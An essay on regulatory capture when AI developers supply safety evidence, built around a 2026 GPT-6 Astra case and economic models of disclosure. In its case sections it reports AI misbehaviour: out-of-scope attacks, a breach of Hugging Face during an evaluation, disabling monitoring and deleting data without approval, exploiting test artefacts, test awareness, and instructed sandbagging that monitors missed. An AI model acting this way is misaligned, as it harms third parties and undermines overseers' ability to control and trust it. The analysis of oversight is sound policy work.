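# Regulatory capture when AI developers supply the information behind their own safety rules

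## How a developer's own information becomes its safety obligation

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influences policymakers through an identifiable mechanism and the resulting policy goes against the public interest. In artificial intelligence (AI), the concern is mainly about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They lobby over safety rules, as firms in most industries do. They also hold most of the information a regulator needs to write and enforce those rules, so they can shape their own obligations without lobbying.

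A developer typically writes a safety framework, a document stating which risks it tests for, which results count as dangerous and what it will do in response. The framework sets thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards. The developer then designs the tests, runs them on its own model, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and publishes the results in a system card, the report released with the model. Some laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, mean a government can then hold the developer to its own framework.

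### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went through this sequence in August and September 2026, when it concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework, which covers three areas (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, start to finish, from nothing more than a high-level goal. (A hardened system is one whose makers have added extra defences.)

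OpenAI's staff decided on this wording, taking outside feedback where they thought it appropriate. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, approves the threat models behind the thresholds. Anyone can read the result and object to it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, one critic called the High threshold for cyber vague and the Critical one extremely high.

OpenAI also chose and ran most of the tests. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. On 1 September it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI distrusted that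 score. In one task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a private set of 20 newer vulnerabilities, on which Astra clearly beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also exploited two zero-days during those tests.

The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's security experts, who had Astra attack a browser and an operating-system kernel without hints. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their build lacked some of the real product's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It compromised the kernel within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the names of both products because many installations may still lack a fix. This is a sound reason for secrecy,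 but it prevents outsiders from repeating the experiment. Even the public benchmark would be hard to rerun, because the version of Astra available to ordinary customers refuses most requests to write exploits.

One outside evaluator (an organisation other than the developer or the government that tests models or reviews safety practices) did check the cyber capabilities. This was Irregular, a security company. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Taken alone, that result sits awkwardly with a threshold whose two conditions both turn on hardened systems. OpenAI's experts may have used different targets or let the model work for longer; they ran it with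 up to 64 subagents. Whatever the explanation, a company bent on playing down the risk had an outside result to hide behind, and OpenAI chose the more severe label. (A reputation for the most capable model on the market has its commercial uses too, so the choice is weaker evidence of candour than it looks.)

The label mattered less to the public than the later judgment that the safeguards were good enough for release. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that the company's leadership makes the final decision. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process. All of these people work for or govern OpenAI. Their decision drew on an internal Safeguards Report. The public received a summary of it, again partly because the full text could help attackers.

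Outside organisations tested parts of the case but had no vote on the release. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to drop its refusals, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, put Astra in simulated security challenges to see whether it would attack targets outside the assignment. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. UK AISI did not have time to complete its tests of how well monitors catch Astra when it works as an agent. Apollo Research had three days for its evaluation. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested.

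The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt therefore ends when OpenAI has written down a standard that it considers adequate. In August the company paused the internal work on Astra that fell short of its new controls, continued smaller-scale work, and on 28 August restarted a large training run for future versions of the model. Whether this followed the framework depends on what the company had specified internally by each date, which outsiders cannot find out.

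OpenAI published the detailed results last, in a system card that appeared on the day of the model's release. This was two days after Axios reported the designation on 1 September in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

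OpenAI (2026) had already made the legal link in May, when it published a document explaining how its practices align with the California act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks. What OpenAI now presents to regulators is therefore based on thresholds that its staff wrote in 2025 for the company's own use.

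### Where the information enters

A developer's information can shape its safety obligations at four points: choosing which risks to cover, setting thresholds, proving compliance and reporting incidents. A regulator might be well informed at one point and know very little at another.

A developer chooses which risks to track before it measures any of them. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The criteria are defensible, but harms that build up slowly, or that nobody yet knows how to measure, will tend to fail them. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision no longer treated mass manipulation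 as a critical risk. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the legal requirements, had a heading for harmful manipulation, probably because of the legal texts. If so, a list of risks drawn up outside the company can restore one that the company has dropped.

The numbers used as safety thresholds are often judgment calls. In one of OpenAI's new biological tests, a model ranks how readily certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. OpenAI set the warning level at a score of 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting it was difficult. Astra scored 0.42 and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45, so both would have exceeded a warning level of 0.40. Nothing suggests that 0.75 is wrong, but a regulator arguing for another figure would have to start from an unpublished dataset that an academic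 collaborator gave to OpenAI.

Proof of compliance depends on which tests count and how the developer scores them. On a set of questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, reasoning that the model might well have been able to answer, which raised the score to 90% and put it above the baseline. OpenAI chose the cautious option and disclosed both figures, but a developer could have reported only the raw score without saying anything false.

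Tests can also stop being useful. OpenAI has retired the evaluations it used to assess High cyber capability because models were scoring near the maximum. It is also dropping a protein-binding test, after staff who read the transcripts noticed that some interim versions of the model had worked out part of the answer from a variable name in the test environment. An outsider with only the final scores would have missed this. A developer can catch such flaws because it has more access, which also lets it choose tests that suit it.

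Regulators learn about incidents last, and through the most limited channel. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Because the attack had a victim, someone outside OpenAI could notice it. OpenAI later stated in *Path to Astra* that its production safeguards would have prevented the attack, a claim that rests on its own retrospective tests.

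Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release, has no such witness. To predict how Astra would behave there, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its employees, with Astra replacing the original agent. Its automated monitor flagged 34 of these simulated tasks as serious, a category that includes switching off monitoring systems and deleting cloud data without approval. If the same behavior occurred in real work, the evidence would be in the company's logs, and the company's staff would decide whether it was serious enough to report outside the company. The *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise puts detection and triage before external reporting in its part on critical incidents.

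### Why regulators use it anyway

The developer knows things about its systems that the regulator does not know and cannot easily check, which economists call information asymmetry. Only the developer holds the model, the records of its training and the logs of its internal use. Some of the evidence on Astra could only have come from OpenAI. The replayed tasks required the company's internal traffic. One measured portion of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, and the searchers could read the model's private reasoning and the company's safeguard policies.

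Outside testers depend on what the developer provides. Apollo Research had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model, GPT-5.5, because it had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. A regulator that refused developer information on principle would have very little to base its rules on. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's, are one attempt to narrow the gap between what developers and outsiders can see.

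However, regulators lack some information because developers don't have it either. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests and hide it, the company's monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behavior reliably. Forcing a developer to disclose everything it knows would not close that kind of gap.

### When influence amounts to capture

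A developer can supply nearly all the evidence behind a rule without capturing policymakers. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. Capture therefore requires a bad outcome, industry influence, and a mechanism that connects them. A government that writes a poor rule without any help from industry has made an ordinary mistake, and a company that persuades a government to adopt a good rule has influenced it without capturing it. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical knowledge.

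Information capture, which works by controlling what policymakers know, is the mechanism most relevant to developers' information. A company can steer which questions come up, select and frame what it discloses, or give officials more material than they can read. This last method is easy to forget when people in the debate usually ask for more disclosure.

The Astra decision does not currently meet the test for regulatory capture. OpenAI had almost total influence over the result, and possible mechanisms include the choice of benchmarks and the unpublished Safeguards Report. But the company made the decision without any policymaker, so there was no policy outcome to judge. There would be one if a regulator adopted the same thresholds as the legal standard, or accepted the developer's finding of "sufficient" safeguards as proof of compliance. Even then, someone would have to show that the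 public was worse off than it would have been under a rule the regulator could have made with better information.

Showing that is hard, partly because people disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but other goals included innovation, competitiveness, community empowerment and legal certainty, and these can conflict. Astra's access rules are an example. With the default safeguards, the model completes 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw is real), compared with 92% for users OpenAI has vetted. Someone who cares most about preventing attacks will probably approve of these rules, but a small security firm still waiting for clearance may see a private company deciding who gets to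 compete.

The same disagreement explains why critics use the word "capture" for opposite complaints. In the classic account, established firms press for strict rules that keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues also apply the term to lobbying that leaves rules too weak or prevents them. Others think that developers' information is indispensable and the risk manageable. The evidence on these views comes from economic theory, experiments, the history of other industries, studies of AI lobbying, the texts of laws, and records of incidents and outside evaluations. No single kind of evidence settles the matter. Theory and experiments show what can happen but not whether it has, other industries differ from AI in ways that may matter, and developers wrote much of the short record on AI.

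## What theories of regulatory capture predict

The best-known theory of capture concerns why an industry would want the state to regulate it. George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

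### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

Stigler's first premise is that the state has a power to coerce that firms lack. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. His second premise is that an industry will often prefer barriers to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. His example was American oil import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have suited the industry equally well if refiners had not had to share it with new entrants.

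The third premise explains why voters put up with this. Suppose a rule costs 100 million households $5 each a year and gives five firms $80 million each a year. The country loses a net $100 million a year, but no household will spend an evening studying the rule to save $5, while it makes sense for each firm to spend millions defending it. The firms can also offer politicians the votes and resources they need. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to back a rival.

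Stigler also listed limits on what an industry can get from regulation. Official procedures are slow and expensive, outsiders gain a say in the industry's affairs, and small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Similarly, an AI law that treats small companies gently may reflect their political weight as much as concern for competition.

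His own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where railways faced less competition from trucks because they mostly carried freight over long distances. This pattern fits his theory well. His figures on occupational licensing were weaker, and he acknowledged that more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

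Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, explained in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) why regulators rarely give an industry everything. In his model an official sets a price, p, to win as much political support, M, as possible. Consumers withdraw support as the price rises, and producers add support as their profit, π, rises. At the price a monopolist would choose, profit is at its peak, so a slightly lower price costs producers almost nothing and still pleases consumers. An official who needs any consumer support will therefore stop short of the monopoly price. In symbols, the best price for the official satisfies

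M_p + M_π · π′(p) = 0,

where M_p (the effect of a higher price on support) is negative and M_π (the effect of higher profit) is positive. The slope of profit, π′(p), must then be positive, which means that producers would still gain from a higher price. If the same logic holds for safety rules, AI developers should usually win some concessions and lose others. A concession is then poor evidence that they control the process.

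According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later argued that even rules that do more good than harm can damage competition. Large firms can therefore gain from a rule they never asked for. For example, large drug companies can absorb the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller American banks to exit.

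### Paying an agency to stay silent

Stigler and Peltzman said little about what happens inside government. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) separates the legislature, which wants good regulation, from the agency that carries it out, which may have other interests. In their model, the outcome depends on what the agency learns and whether it reports it to the legislature.

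In a simplified version, a government needs a firm to supply a public good. The firm's costs are either 100 or 70, and only the firm knows which. To be sure of getting the good, the government offers 100. A firm with costs of 70 accepts and keeps the other 30. This 30 is its information rent, the gain a regulated firm makes because the regulator does not know what the firm knows. An agency then investigates and sometimes finds proof of the true cost. If it reports a cost of 70, the government pays 70 and the rent disappears.

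The firm would therefore pay up to 30 for the agency's silence. The payment can be any favour, including a lucrative job later. If the government rewards the agency with 20 for each such report, the firm can offer 25, so the agency gains 5 by staying quiet and the firm keeps 5 of its rent. To stop the deal, the government has to offer at least 30.

A secret favour usually costs the giver more than it is worth to the receiver. If the firm must spend 1.5 for every 1 of value that reaches the agency, its 30 buys a favour worth only 20, and a reward of 20 is enough. The general condition is

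s ≥ R / (1 + c),

where s is the agency's reward for reporting, R is the firm's information rent and c is the extra cost of delivering one unit of favour (0.5 in the example).

A legislature can meet the condition by raising the reward s, at taxpayers' expense. It can also raise c, for example by restricting the jobs officials may take after leaving office, or reduce the rent R. If the rent were 12 instead of 30, a reward of 8 would be enough. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the government reduces the rent by reimbursing more of the firm's actual costs, which weakens the firm's incentive to save money. A contract that looks wasteful may therefore be a sensible defence against capture.

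In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm wants the agency to stay silent only when the agency finds that the firm's costs are low. By the same reasoning, an AI developer has little reason to hide evidence that a safeguard is expensive, but good reason to hide evidence that it is cheap or that a model failed a test. Laffont and Tirole also concluded that an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping the legislature badly informed.

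Repeated dealings with a regulator make firms more secretive. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to Tirole's Nobel prize, describes a two-period model in which the regulator cannot bind itself beyond the first period. A firm expects that revealing low costs in the first period will bring worse terms in the second, so it holds back. Laffont and Tirole proved that no first-period contract can then make every type of firm reveal its costs. Similarly, an AI developer that volunteers a thorough safety test could find that next year's law requires it, and regret having volunteered.

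One weakness of the model as a guide to AI is that it assumes officials are selfish, while Tirole's later work allows that some want to do the right thing. A more serious problem is that the agency has to discover something before anyone can pay it to stay quiet. In the Astra case most of the evidence never left OpenAI, and a company does not need to pay officials to keep quiet about logs they have not seen. Models of biased communication, in which the regulator relies on what an interested party chooses to tell it, fit that situation better.

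### Capture without a deal

Other theories explain capture without any payment. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, described information capture in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Nothing in the process makes participants keep their comments short, so a firm can send in large amounts of technical material, all of it accurate, and the agency has to work through it. Public-interest groups with small budgets can't keep up and drop out, so officials end up discussing the details mostly with industry.

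A regulator with only a few technical staff could receive all the information it asked for and still miss something important in a long system card. The length of these documents is not evidence that AI developers are deliberately overloading regulators, since thorough testing also produces long reports.

In James Kwak's theory of cultural capture, as Moss and Carpenter summarize it in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, regulators absorb an industry's worldview so thoroughly that they sincerely think they serve the public by advancing the industry's agenda. The economist Luigi Zingales extends this concern to the experts whom agencies consult. If a profession depends on an industry, its seemingly neutral advice may already favor that industry before it reaches an official. In AI, this concern most obviously applies to researchers and outside evaluators who need developers' cooperation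 to do their work.

Cultural capture is hard to test because an official who agrees with industry may simply have been persuaded by good arguments. The political scientist Nolan McCarty makes the related argument that, in complex industries, regulators who need specialised information from business may make decisions that favour business even while they pursue the public interest. The result can still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. This is the most developed theoretical case for the view that developers' information is indispensable and the risk manageable, but it includes no threshold for how much favour is too much.

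### Weak capture, strong capture and the burden of proof

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss argue that people diagnose capture far too readily. They define it as regulation that industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. This is stricter than the definition Wei and colleagues use, because it also requires intent and a repeated pattern. Reviewing the book in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* (New Rambler Review), Philip Wallach called the definition exceptionally demanding and noted that Carpenter and Moss admit that probably no case meets it without controversy.

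The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large American textile firms stopped seeking changes to cotton dust limits once they had complied with them. He inferred that the firms valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or broad public support could also explain why the firms stopped. A frontier developer that supports a law requiring the safety framework it already has is in much the same position, and its support also has several possible explanations.

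Even a frank statement of intent to influence a regulator does not prove capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' new federal regulator, because it would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have since quoted the letter as evidence of capture. But it is a prediction by someone with a stake in the outcome, and showing capture also requires evidence of what the Commission did.

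Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if the regulation is still worth having despite it, and strong if it is not. A regulation is worth having if its benefits, minus its costs and the loss due to capture, are at least some minimum. Suppose that minimum is zero, and a safety law would bring benefits of 100 at a cost of 60. If lobbying causes a loss of 25, the law still yields a net benefit of 15 and capture is weak. If lobbying causes a loss of 50, the law does net harm of 10 and capture is strong.

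Only strong capture justifies abolishing the rule, and Moss and Carpenter suspect that it is quite rare. With weak capture, repairing the rule serves the public better than abolishing it. This distinction is less useful when lobbying prevents a law from passing, because there is no regulation whose benefits anyone can measure.

### Two opposed predictions for AI

First, Stigler's account predicts that large developers will seek costly rules that shut out rivals if compliance has a large fixed cost and newcomers threaten the leaders' profits. Moss and Carpenter call this entry-barrier capture. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half the revenue of one with $10 million. The added cost would be even smaller for a frontier developer that already runs similar tests.

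The barrier may not be worth much. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few newcomers can try, with or without an audit. Stigler thought that some industries gain little from regulation because they cannot control substitutes, and foreign models that anyone can download are such substitutes. Many buyers of AI are also large businesses. Stigler expected organised customers to resist rules that raise the prices they pay, and he found that licensed occupations worked for business employers less often than unlicensed ones.

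The second prediction is that large developers will seek weak rules and the right to police themselves. Safeguards can delay a release, use up computing power and restrict what customers may do, and the heaviest duties tend to fall on the most capable models. A frontier developer therefore faces burdens that a smaller rival may escape. It also benefits from knowing more than the regulator (its information rent), which gives it a reason to resist government testing. Moss and Carpenter call capture that weakens regulation corrosive capture, and they believe it is now probably much more common in American regulation than capture that creates entry barriers. They base this mostly on health, safety and environmental rules, which resemble AI safety rules more than the airline and trucking licences Stigler had in mind do.

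The text of a bill and the record of who lobbied for what can help tell the two apart.

| Observable sign | If developers want barriers | If developers want weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| Size cut-offs | They ask for low cut-offs or none, so that small firms must comply | They ask for high cut-offs or narrow definitions that leave out their own models |
| Exemptions | They oppose exemptions for start-ups, academics and openly released models | They seek exemptions for internal deployment, trade secrets and existing practices |
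| Fixed audit costs | Every firm pays roughly the same amount, whatever its size | No audit is compulsory, or the developer picks the auditor and the scope |
| Support for a bill | Large developers back it and smaller rivals oppose it | Large developers oppose it until legislators remove the costly duties |
| Who sets the standard | A licensing body that can refuse entry | The developer, through its own safety framework |

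None of these signs is decisive. A high cut-off counts against the barrier theory, but legislators may have chosen it to spare small firms, as the oil quotas did. A company's public support for a bill is especially ambiguous, since it may endorse a mild law to head off a stricter one. Comparing successive drafts with each company's private requests is more informative, when those requests become public.

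Both predictions can be true. A developer would do best under a law that requires extensive documents and audits, which a newcomer would struggle to afford, but lets each company choose its own thresholds, so the standards need not be demanding. Developers also have different interests. One may want a barrier that another is lobbying to remove, so it may be wrong to treat the industry as a single group.

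### Who makes the accusation

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues against rules written for particular technologies, on the grounds that organised interests shape such rules in favour of incumbents and that "the Googles and Facebooks of the world" are likely to write their own constraints. Dickinson would rely instead on general law, including liability for harm. His argument applies Stigler's theory of capture to technology companies and has the same weakness, because showing that incumbents have a motive to shape rules does not show that they succeeded.

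In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that California's act, which the company had supported, exempts firms with annual revenue below $500 million. Based on the signs above, that exemption counts against the barrier theory, but it does not show whether the duties on large developers are strong enough.

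People who worry about self-policing want the state to take over some of the work that developers now do themselves. They may think a law that Sacks would call a barrier is too weak to matter.

The accusers can have commercial interests as well. Sacks came to his post from venture capital, and investors in young AI companies gain if a costly rule disappears. A large developer also gains if talk of capture discredits regulation in general. Long before the AI debate, Carpenter and Moss noticed that casual claims of capture often come with a demand to scrap the rule or the agency, and they suspected that some of the fatalism about fixing capture was strategic. An accuser with a commercial interest may still be right, but both accusations and denials of capture need the same evidence whoever makes them.

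## Models of a regulator who depends on an interested informant

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much a decision-maker can learn from someone with a stake in the decision. How much an AI regulator can learn from a developer's account depends on whether the regulator can check the developer's claims, whether the developer has run any tests, who designed them, and whether anyone else can object.

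The regulator in the models below is rational and knows that the developer has an interest in the outcome, so its estimates are right on average. It still makes worse decisions because some of the developer's information doesn't reach it.

### Claims the regulator cannot check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed party who can make any claim without penalty but cannot prove it. Suppose a developer knows how strict the safety rule for its new system needs to be, on a scale from 0 (no safeguards) to 1 (the strictest possible). The regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. It wants a rule that matches the need, while the developer wants one that is 0.1 laxer. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wants.

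The developer cannot credibly name an exact figure. If the regulator took the figure at face value, a developer whose system needed 0.6 would say 0.5. If the regulator began adding 0.1 to correct for this, the developer would say 0.4.

A vaguer statement can be credible, because the only lie available is then a large one. Suppose the developer says either "low" or "high", with the dividing line at some need t. After "low" the regulator's best rule is the middle of the range from 0 to t, which is t/2. After "high" it is (1 + t)/2. A developer exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two rules, so the rule it wants, t − 0.1, has to lie halfway between them:

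t − 0.1 = (1 + 2t)/4

This gives t = 0.7, and the two rules are 0.35 and 0.85. A developer whose system needs a rule of 0.8 would prefer one of 0.7. Saying "high" gets it a rule 0.15 away from the one it prefers, and saying "low" gets it one 0.35 away, so it tells the truth.

Adding a "medium" does not work, because the same halfway condition requires each range to be 0.4 (four times the bias) narrower than the range below it. Three ranges of width w, w − 0.4 and w − 0.8 add up to 1 only if w is about 0.73, which would make the top range's width negative.

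The regulator's average loss is the variance that remains after it has heard the message. For a range of width w in which all values are equally likely, the variance is w²/12. With no information, that is 1/12, or about 0.083. With two messages it is

0.7 × (0.7²/12) + 0.3 × (0.3²/12) ≈ 0.031,

so two vague words remove nearly two-thirds of the uncertainty. For a general bias b the dividing line is t = 0.5 + 2b. At b = 0.25 the line reaches 1, the developer always says "low", and the regulator learns nothing.

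Crawford and Sobel proved that credible statements take the form of ranges under fairly general conditions and that, with some further assumptions, the regulator does better as the two sides' interests converge. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands. The developer also loses from the vagueness. It loses, on average, the same variance plus 0.01 for its bias, so before it knows its own results it would prefer to be able to prove them. This is one reason a developer might sincerely welcome outside checks.

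The regulator in this example would do even better by letting the developer write the rule. The rule would always be 0.1 too lax, for a loss of 0.1² = 0.01, compared with 0.031 when the regulator sets it on the developer's advice. Letting the developer decide remains better until the bias reaches about 0.29, the square root of 1/12. This result is probably the strongest theoretical argument for holding developers to safety frameworks they wrote themselves.

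For AI, the weakest assumption is that the regulator knows the size of the bias. Suppose it believes the bias is 0.1, and so sets a rule of 0.35 when the developer reports "low" and 0.85 when it reports "high". If the developer actually wants rules 0.3 laxer than needed, it reports "low" whenever the rule it wants is below 0.6, the midpoint of the two rules. This happens whenever the need is below 0.9, so a system that needs a rule of 0.85 gets one of 0.35. Letting the developer set the rule would also lead to a loss of 0.09 instead of the expected 0.01, slightly more than if the regulator had asked nobody.

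### Claims the regulator can check

Regulators do much better when the developer can withhold information but cannot lie about it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of apples. If the seller says a box holds at least six apples, and anyone can count them later, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same logic, if a developer says its model "blocks at least 90% of dangerous requests", a regulator should take that to mean exactly 90%.

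Suppose every developer has a safety test result between 0 and 1, with all results equally likely, and the regulator treats each system according to its best estimate of the result. If no developer published, that estimate would be 0.5, so developers with results above 0.5 would publish. The average of the rest would then be 0.25, so developers above 0.25 would publish too, and this would continue until only the developer with the worst result had nothing to gain from publishing. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result and gave a regulated firm facing its regulator as one example.

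This does not require a disclosure law, but the regulator has to treat silence as bad news. An agency that must defend its decisions in court may find it hard to penalise a company for something it did not submit. Laboratory experiments can test whether people are this suspicious in practice.

The argument also assumes that the regulator knows a result exists. Milgrom states that the listener must be able to check the claim "I have reported everything I know" as well as the individual facts. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argues that company managers keep quiet about forecasts that would move the share price because outsiders cannot tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who has none.

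Suppose only half of 100 developers have a test result, and a developer without one cannot prove it. Let x be the regulator's estimate for a silent developer. A developer with a result publishes it if it is above x and stays silent if it is below. The silent group then contains the 50 developers without a result, whose systems average 0.5, and 50x developers who are hiding one, whose systems average x/2. The regulator's estimate has to equal the average of the whole group:

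x = (50 × 0.5 + 50x × x/2) / (50 + 50x)

This simplifies to x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so x = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. About 21 of the 50 developers with results withhold them. Their systems average 0.21, but the regulator rates them 0.41. The 50 developers without results are worse off, because the regulator also rates their systems 0.41 instead of 0.5.

A duty to test works by removing a developer's excuse that it has no results. If a share q of developers have results, the equation for the cut-off x becomes qx² + 2(1 − q)x = 1 − q. The cut-off falls to 0.24 with 90% tested and to 0.09 with 99% tested. Under a duty to publish results but not to produce them, a developer can still claim to have none. Even with a legal duty to disclose, firms may withhold results. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that firms under such a duty still weigh the penalty for hiding something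 against the benefit.

This matters a lot for tests of internal deployment. If OpenAI had not mentioned replaying its employees' past tasks with Astra, outsiders would probably never have known there was a result to ask for.

Developers may later publish results they had withheld. Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, points out that managers can reveal their earlier withholding this way. This happens if investors learn of bad news independently and the managers then release information showing it is less bad than feared. In the example with half of developers tested, suppose an accident reveals that a system's safety is below 0.5. The range of possible safety levels is now half as wide, so the cut-off for publishing also halves, to 0.21, and a developer that had withheld a result of 0.3 now wants to publish it. The regulator should ask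 when the developer obtained the reassuring result. If the tests took place after the accident, as OpenAI's retrospective tests following the Hugging Face attack did, publishing the results late is no evidence that the developer hid them.

The regulator may also lack time to check all the evidence. Milgrom found that when a listener can absorb only some of the evidence, the informed party shows the most favourable pieces. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests whose scores are spread uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the regulator has time for five. If the developer shows its best five, they will average about 0.86, although all 20 average 0.5. (The expected scores of the top five are 16/21, 17/21 and so on up to 20/21.) A regulator that knows there were 20 tests can roughly correct for the selection, but one that doesn't may think the system is excellent.

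Some qualities are too expensive to verify. Grossman suggested that a warranty can take the place of proof in such cases, since a buyer who cannot judge how well a car is built can still see whether it breaks down. Buyers then have reason to suspect that a seller who refuses a full warranty has a poor product. The AI equivalent would be a developer accepting full liability for harm its system causes. But Grossman's argument requires the chance of a breakdown to depend only on the quality of the seller's product, and harm from AI also depends on users. The developer must also be able to pay, which is doubtful when OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

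Many real statements fall between hard proof and talk in which lying carries no penalty. In Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an informed party can lie but suffers some loss for doing so. Penalties for false statements in a system card would work this way, provided someone could eventually discover that the statements were false.

### When the developer designs the test

A developer can influence a regulator's decision even if it must run tests, must publish the results and never lies. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how, using the example of a prosecutor who chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the outcome honestly to a judge. The example applies directly to AI, with the developer as the prosecutor and the regulator as the judge.

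Suppose that of 100 new systems, 30 are safe and 70 are not. The developers and the regulator know these proportions but not which systems are safe. The regulator approves a system if it is at least 50% confident that the system is safe. Without a test, it is only 30% confident in each system, so it approves none. With a perfect test, it would approve the 30 safe systems.

A blunter test suits the developers better. It should pass all 30 safe systems, and then as many unsafe ones as it can without pushing the regulator's confidence in a pass below 50%. That allows 30 unsafe systems through, or 3/7 of the 70. Sixty systems pass, half of them are safe, and the regulator approves all 60. In general,

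share approved = share that is safe / confidence required,

which here is 0.3/0.5 = 60%.

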